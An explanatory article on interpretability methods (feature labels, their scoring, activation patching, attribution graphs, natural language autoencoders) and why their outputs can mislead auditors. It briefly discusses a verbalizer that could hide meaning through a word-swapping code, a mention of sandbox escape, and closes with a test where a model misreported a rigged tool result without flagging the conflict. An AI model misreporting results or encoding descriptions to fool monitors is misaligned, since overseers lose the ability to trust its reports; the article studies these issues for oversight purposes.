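Researchers use language models to name features because there can be millions of them, too many to name by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and asked what the snippets had in common. One feature's snippets included "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". At their prices, a million labels would cost about $200. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels for many open models, and an outside auditor would probably start there.

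The same researchers score a label by whether another language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. In *detection*, the scoring model gets the label and a mixture of snippets, and picks the ones that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. In *simulation*, an older method, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, which takes many times more compute.

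A label can have low *recall*, which is the share of activating texts that it picks out, or low *precision*, which is the share of the texts it picks out that activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall but low precision, because it also picks out "stop" in other contexts. The label "stop after don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "won't stop".

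### A good score for a bad label

Suppose an auditor examines a model that rates CVs and finds a feature labelled "gaps in employment", but the feature actually responds to breaks that applicants took to look after children. The auditor has 10,000 passages from CVs.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a gap in employment | 95 | 405 | 500 |
| Passage mentions no gap | 5 | 9,495 | 9,500 |
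| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The label matches 95 of the 100 passages that activate the feature, so its recall is 95 per cent. But it matches 500 passages in all, so its precision is 95/500, or 19 per cent.

A common scoring method would miss this. The auditor tests the label on the 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones drawn at random. Only 405 of the 9,900 inactive passages mention a gap, so about four of the random 100 will. The label correctly classifies 95 of the active passages and about 96 of the inactive ones, so its precision in this test appears to be 95/99, or 96 per cent. Most of the random passages are about degrees and previous jobs, and hardly any are about redundancy or illness, where the label would be wrong. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and suggested taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar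 features.

If the feature lowers an applicant's rating, the model is marking down parents, probably mostly mothers, which could be unlawful discrimination. A hiring manager who sees only the label will conclude that the model marks down anyone with a gap, which the employer might be willing to defend. If the feature has no effect on ratings, the model could still be penalising the 81 per cent of gaps that never activated it in another way, but the manager might conclude that gaps don't affect ratings.

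Real features show the same pattern. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for features that matched letters of the alphabet in 36 autoencoders. In the most common case, the best feature was active on nearly all of a letter's tokens (the median recall was 0.97), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, so only about a third of them belonged to the letter. Only 5 per cent of the features closely matched their letter, and the usual scores did not show the difference.

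*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia labeled "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a language model used that label to write a sentence about web pages, the feature's activation was zero. A sentence about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

### Weak examples, other languages and missing features

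Labelling programs often use only the snippets that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are concise and describe those snippets well, but become less accurate as the activation gets weaker. Labels based on snippets from the whole range of activation strengths had better coverage, though some were too vague to be useful. If the scoring also uses only the strongest examples, the score won't reflect the inaccuracy at weaker activations.

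A label can also hold in one language and fail in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. He took features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and whose labels described its content. At the deepest layer he tested, these features missed 7.3 per cent of the sentences when he reworded them in English and 30.1 per cent when they were in Serbian. Choosing the features by their activity in English and Russian probably exaggerates that gap, but it can't explain why they missed more Serbian sentences in Cyrillic (34.6 per cent) than in Latin script (25.6 per cent), since the words are the same in both. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about Hu Jintao, a former president of China, except when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic.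 An official who relied on that label to monitor political content would have missed the Cyrillic version.

Sometimes a feature is inactive on a relevant text because a narrower feature is active instead. The training loss penalizes every active feature, so it can be lower if a "math" feature stays at zero whenever an "algebra" feature is active. Researchers call this *absorption*, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats it as a special case of features failing to activate on texts they should cover. A reviewer who checks only the "math" feature would miss these algebra texts.

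The concept a reviewer cares about may have no feature. Korznikov and colleagues measured how often this happens by building artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, some much more common than others, and training four types of autoencoder on them. All four autoencoders captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a success. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

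Real activations may be easier to split than these artificial ones, but the bias towards common features follows from the loss, because leaving out a rare concept adds little to the average error. The behaviours that worry reviewers, such as a model concealing a failed test, are rare in ordinary web text. A report that no deception feature was active is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has shown that a feature for that kind of deception exists and activates when the deception occurs.

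Conversely, many features can share the same name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. McCann calculates that a reader given only a label would be about as uncertain which feature it referred to as if choosing among seven. The collection includes many grammatical features, which probably raises the figure. Even so, if an auditor reports that "the plural nouns feature" had no effect, a reviewer should ask about the other 100 features with that label.

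### What a high score is evidence of

A label can score well without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open research models, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores dropped to near chance only when Heap and colleagues fed a model fresh random numbers for every token, so that a repeated word no longer produced the same input.

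A random network still passes on which word came in, and a feature that is active on one particular word is easy to label. A label can therefore score high because of a pattern in the text, even when the network has had no training. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training.

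Neither result shows that trained models contain only word detectors. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. The usual label scores largely don't reflect this difference.

The tests can also contain clues to the right answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. Snippets with wrong marks averaged 3.6 marks, and those with correct marks averaged 1.9. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the label, but Chen had given the rule the number of marks in the wrong snippets. A similar rule without that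 information still scored 90.2 per cent on another 500 features, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, so their scores may be genuine. But a score of 84 per cent is poor evidence for a label if 90 per cent is possible without one. On ordinary text without such clues, a model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it had the right label and at 0.01 when it had another feature's label. The labels therefore carried some information, though the correlation was modest.

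Scores also depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of texts, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label together affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7 per cent. On most measures, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, so a safety report that showed a board the "ten most interpretable features" might have shown ten others after a different draw. Detection was the most stable scoring method, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout.

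Using AI judges is probably a smaller problem. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgements of labels 97.3 per cent of the time. The same paper introduces a training method that reduces absorption but hardly changes label scores, so better features do not necessarily produce better scores.

### When a feature is active and what it does

The usual kind of label, even when accurate, describes only the texts that activate a feature. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that raised the probability of words such as "she" and "her". Nobody could have guessed this from the jumble of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks that activated it. Paulo and colleagues describe another feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, though the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern.

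To cover such cases, Paulo and colleagues use *intervention scoring*. They turn a feature up while the model writes, then ask how much more probable the label seems to a second model given the altered text than given ordinary text:

score = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

A positive score means that the text changed towards what the label describes. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a recognisable effect on the text. The measure also distinguished a trained autoencoder from a random one, but this only partly answers Heap and colleagues, who randomised the language model itself. Showing that a feature caused a particular decision, such as an applicant's low rating, takes a more specific experiment than measuring its general effect on text.

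### Training models to write the labels

Some researchers now train a language model to label features directly, without using snippets. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted features from Llama-3.1-8B into a copy of the same model and trained it to produce Neuronpedia's labels. On features the trained model had not seen, its labels scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's. Copying the label of the most similar known feature scored 58.5, and the untrained model scored 40.1. The trained model needed 0.8 per cent of the data to match the copying method.

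Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own internals. Their best version of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored slightly lower than the target model on features and far lower on whole activations (34 against 50). But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target itself, which suggests that being similar to the target matters more than being the same model.

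A model trained on Neuronpedia's labels can also learn their mistakes. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filtered out poor labels before training a similar system, but even its best version agreed with the remaining labels only 52 to 56 per cent of the time on features from across the whole autoencoder. A system by He and colleagues instead uses the network to check the labels. It proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts from each, and training favours the label whose text activates the feature most. This penalises labels that sound right but produce texts that don't activate the feature. It may also reward labels that are too narrow, since one very strong example is enough to win. For example, texts written from the label "stop after don't" would all activate EleutherAI's "stop" feature, but the label would still miss "won't stop".

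### How good current labels are

The most direct way to check a feature's label is to read it beside the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Meng and colleagues did this for 200 random features from one layer of Gemma-3-27B, using an autoencoder that Google DeepMind released in 2025. For 155 of them, the texts had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have been right. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, which is 11.5 per cent of all 200. This result covers one very large autoencoder at one layer, and some features respond to clearer patterns, but a label picked at random from such a list is probably wrong.

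Better labelling models produce better labels for the features that can be labelled. He et al. scored labels out of 100 by how reliably texts written from them activated the feature. They tested two layers in each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, scored between 16 and 38. Labels by GPT-5 reached 54, those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 56, and those by the researchers' own trained system reached 58, but none of them scored above 27 in the hardest layer.

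Changes to the autoencoder have had mixed results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that lets unusually large activations bypass the autoencoder. It raised label scores on Pythia-1.4B from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, but lowered them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The best recent result comes from readers who were not machine-learning researchers. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features from a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were active features they predicted would be inactive. The experts had some of the best labels available, because the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest label scores. A reviewer given a single label in a report needs to know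 whether it came from a similar selection or from a list like the one Meng and colleagues checked.

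## How a feature is shown to matter: causal tests and circuits

A feature's label does not show whether the feature influenced a particular answer. Researchers investigate this by reading the network's internal state or by changing it, but only changing it can show whether the feature had an effect.

### Reading with the logit lens

The *logit lens* is a reading method that applies the unembedding step early, at a layer ℓ before the last. (Its name comes from the scores that this step produces, which researchers call logits.) In symbols:

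p(ℓ) = softmax(W · LN(h(ℓ)))

This gives a ranking of words for every token at every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", Lincroft and colleagues found that the activation on "Tower" at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Early layers often produce words with no apparent connection to the prompt, while later layers converge on the answer.

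At a workshop for philosophy students, one participant gave a smaller Llama model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". These rankings showed only that some activations came close to "steward". They didn't establish that the model started from a stereotype and then corrected it, because later layers may never have used that information, and the model might have produced "co" without it.

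### Two prompts and three runs

Activation patching, by contrast, changes the internal state. In the Colosseum example, the model first ran normally on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts and answered "Paris" and "Rome". A third run repeated the Colosseum prompt but replaced the layer 20 activation on "um" with the one from "Tower". The remaining 60 layers ran as usual, and the model answered "Paris".

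The second and third runs differ only in that one replacement, so the replacement caused the change. Researchers would call the activation from "Tower" *causally sufficient*, meaning putting it there was enough to produce "Paris" in this prompt.

This is a much narrower finding than "layer 20 stores the city". The patch moved 8,192 numbers together, so it doesn't show which feature among them mattered. The same patch might also fail for Big Ben and London. With 80 layers and about ten tokens, there are about 800 places to patch, and researchers normally test many of them, with many pairs of prompts, before drawing a conclusion. If the answer had stayed at "Rome", the patched place could still have been important, because a network can hold the same information in several places.

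### Removing neurons

Researchers can also remove part of the network instead of copying something into it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The open model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 24 per cent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91 per cent.

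Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is a sensible control, but it can still mislead. Yavuz gave a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm, and measured the *margin*, which is the right option's score minus the wrong one's. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the margin by 24 per cent. A safety report could easily describe the selected neurons as the ones that store capitals.

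Yavuz then replaced each neuron's value with its value from a different capital question, and the margin hardly changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so although the model depended on these neurons, there was no sign that they held anything specific to Paris.

### Building an attribution graph

Patching and removal test one place or group at a time. An *attribution graph* diagrams a chain of steps from the words of a prompt to the model's next word. Researchers use it to look for *circuits*, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers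 wanted to know whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorised the answer.

They began by building a readable stand-in for the feed-forward networks. This stand-in, a *transcoder*, resembles a sparse autoencoder in using only a few features at a time. But it predicts what a layer's feed-forward network will add, instead of rebuilding an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

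f̂(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · z(1) + D(2→ℓ) · z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · z(ℓ)

Here z(k) lists the activity of the features at layer k, D(k→ℓ) holds the patterns they write at layer ℓ, and f̂(ℓ) predicts the feed-forward network's real output, f(ℓ). The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

The stand-in isn't very accurate on its own, with an average error of 21.7 per cent on Haiku. For a smaller research model, the best stand-in gave the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that were easy for the model or that it got wrong.

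The researchers therefore correct the stand-in for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original run, and at every layer they add back whatever the stand-in missed. These additions appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the corrected stand-in can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the stand-in reaches the answer in the same way as the original.

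With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = z(s) · w(s→t)

Here z(s) is the activity of the source feature and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target. The influences on a target add up to its total input. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a strength of 0.5, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the total input to "say Austin" is 5, "Texas" accounts for 40 per cent of it.

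The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software *prunes* it, keeping the parts that most influence the answer. The table shows four versions of a graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for a prompt about an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of influence that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned features.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
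|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, researchers label the remaining features and group those that seem to do the same job. For example, they combined three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts into one box in a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough, so they did it by hand. In the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which joins with "say a capital" to produce "say Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

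### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers had to test the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, as the graph predicted. In a stronger test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step representing the state in this prompt, alongside the shortcut.

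Some results fit the predictions less well. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later.

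Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they obtained "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. If each attempt takes three hours, successful or not, one satisfying account takes about 12 hours on average.

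Reviewers also can't choose prompts that are easy to analyze. A board member wants an explanation of the command a model used to escape its sandbox, and that command may have come after thousands of words of earlier text.

A lot of what the graphs leave out happens in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" in the question. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. A hiring model that chooses between "strong", "good", "fair" and "low" could well pose the same problem.

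Unusual inputs are also hard to analyze. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for password-stealing software by scrambling its letters and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. Reviewers are often most interested in inputs like this.

A successful graph still covers just one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, compares the graphs to traces of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model does addition in general. Similarly, a graph for one rejected applicant would not show a hiring manager how the model treats applicants in general.

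### Cheaper graphs in 2026

This work has since become much cheaper. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that a full annotation by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. They gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. The system found a group for the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

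GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt, so it could have proposed a group for Texas from that alone. But suppressing the features it chose made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made that answer more likely, so it had found features that mattered. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about. All of these tests used one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

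Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group features by which words in the prompt activate them and which answers they promote. They used this method to find groups of features behind harmful medical advice that Llama 3.1 8B gave in response to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. They still choose the number of groups by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents study each part of a known circuit, a job that has usually taken several researchers a long time.

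These systems reduce the time and money needed to interpret a graph. Better grouping doesn't remove error nodes or explain attention, so a graph annotated for 5 cents can be just as incomplete as one that took two hours to annotate.

### When several accounts pass

Even if an account passes its tests, a different account may pass them too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

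Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they removed the rest of the network. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the steps. They counted a match as perfect only if changing a step in the procedure always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

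As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based accounts rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they perform many tasks.

That hope has not held up well so far. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in a language model. Yavuz found cases of this in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. For questions like the one about *The Lion King*, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This switched the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons.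 In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer, mostly when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer before patching.

Having several explanations may not matter much if they are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A reviewer who only needs predictions could use either.

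Unlike XOR, a hiring model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that accounts which fit the tested data equally well can make different predictions about new data. Suppose that in last year's applications, nearly everyone over 50 had a gap in employment and hardly anyone younger did. The account that the model penalises gaps and the account that it penalises age might both pass every test on those applications, but only the first would predict a penalty for a 30-year-old who had stopped working for two years to care for a parent.

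Some philosophers and researchers reply that accounts can be ranked by how well they predict new cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that matching a network to a procedure is not enough, but that a procedure expressed in terms native to the network is likely to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that researchers can match almost any network to any procedure if they allow arbitrarily complicated translations between activations and steps. Such translations scored over 80 per cent even on models with random weights. Allowing only simple linear translations avoids this problem but may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way.

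Experimental evidence supports ranking accounts in this way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that selects circuits for stability. Across image and language models, the selected circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and worked better on unfamiliar data.

The reply is convincing only if someone tests the accounts on new inputs. The usual score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that this score can be higher for the worse of two circuits. In one set of comparisons where this happened, choosing circuits by their score lowered performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

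### The choices behind a one-line finding

A report might summarise the Dallas experiment as "The model identifies the state before it names the capital". That summary is fair, but it leaves out several expert judgements it depends on. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". The table shows how such judgements can affect a finding.

| Choice | Common practice | What another choice might change |
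|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Publish examples where the method worked | Other prompts may show a different mechanism, or none that anyone can follow |
| Layer | Try several layers and use the one with the largest effect | The effect may be much smaller at a typical layer |
| Baseline | Set features to zero or a negative value, or copy a value from another prompt | Neurons that matter by one standard may not matter by another, as with Yavuz's capitals |
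| Pruning threshold | Keep the parts with the most influence | Weaker paths may appear or disappear |
| Grouping | Combine features that seem to do the same job | "Texas" could have its own box or share one with neighbouring states |

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much choices like these can matter together. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contributed most and how many parts were involved.

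Two settings picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5 per cent) attributed it to a few parts, mainly in late layers.

The overall figure probably exaggerates the disagreement between careful analysts. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and gave the right answer only about half the time, so a careful analyst would probably have rejected them. But among circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections, the statements still differed in more than half of the pairs. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring method, the single choice with the largest effect, lowered the overall figure only to 59.4 per cent.

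Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would suggest, and found that they weren't. Two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than chance would predict. The experiment covers one task and one small model from 2019, so the figures for current models could be higher or lower. In this case, though, a provider could have filed either of the two most common statements in good faith, and an official who read one would have had no reason to suspect the other existed.

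## Tools that describe internal states in sentences

An expert has to turn labelled features and attribution graphs into something a reviewer can read. Since 2024, researchers have also trained verbalizers, like the one Anthropic used for its safety report, to translate activations directly into English sentences.

### Questions about an activation

Early verbalizers answered questions. In LatentQA, a method from 2024, a researcher gives a language model an activation and a question about it in plain English, and the model writes an answer. Inside the model every token is a list of numbers anyway, so the researcher can put a placeholder in the prompt and insert the activation there. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives one version of the insertion as

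r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here r is the verbalizer's list of numbers at the placeholder, h is the activation, and the double bars stand for length. The formula rescales h to the length of r and then adds it to r, so that neither outweighs the other.

Training a verbalizer requires activations paired with questions and correct answers. LatentQA gets them from conversations that begin with an instruction. If the instruction was to build a paradox out of quantum mechanics, the researchers know that a correct answer about how the assistant engages the user will mention paradoxes and quantum mechanics. *Activation Oracles* (2025) added yes-or-no questions and the task of predicting the words around an activation, which has an endless supply of correct answers. An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer with this broader training, and its developers want it to handle questions very unlike those it was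 trained on.

The wording of a question can suggest its answer, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles at Anthropic and found that simply rewording the questions moved the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. When asked to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name. These oracles were trained on a narrow set of data, and better ones may invent less. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could.

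Somebody also has to think of the question. A board member looking into an incident may not know what to ask.

### A round trip through English

A *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without being asked a question. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The *reconstructor* receives only that text and estimates the original activation. A description counts as good if the estimate is close to the original.

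Plain copies can't do this, because a model that hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Training begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages of ordinary text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the passage, not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to imitate another model's guesses.

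The main stage uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes a description, the reconstructor turns it into a new activation ĥ, and the score is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

A perfect reconstruction receives a reward of zero, the highest possible. The reconstructor trains on the same examples to reduce its error. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The warm start prevents this, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the wording it learned during the warm start.

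Researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The bottom of the fraction is the error of a lazy reconstructor that ignores the text and always answers with the average. If the lazy error is 0.50 and the real one is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

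Each description takes about 500 tokens. Descriptions for every token on a 500-word page would fill about 500 pages and cover only one layer. In practice, researchers read the descriptions at selected tokens or have another model search them, and the reviewer sees the excerpts that somebody picked.

### A score that ignores truth

Neither the reward nor the FVE depends on whether a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

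Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Suppose that a rule s swaps certain words wherever they occur, such as "honest" and "deceptive". The verbalizer applies s to every description z, and the reconstructor, R, undoes the swap before it starts work. Then

R(s⁻¹(s(z))) = R(z)

so every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is every score. But a person who took the text at face value would now think an honest model was deceptive.

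Complete codes of this kind seem to be rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse. Denamganaï, however, found signs of a private convention in one of two tools for open models.

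False details in ordinary English are more common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can tell everyone in an office who is meant, even if it refers to a man who is two metres tall.

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader and *faithful* if it matches what the network did. The warm start and the penalty favour plausible English, and the reward favours text that identifies the activation. The training never checks whether the text is faithful.

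### The rigged calculator

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its software tools. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

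The record shows that the model misreported the result, but not whether it overlooked the 492, distrusted it or hid it on purpose. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

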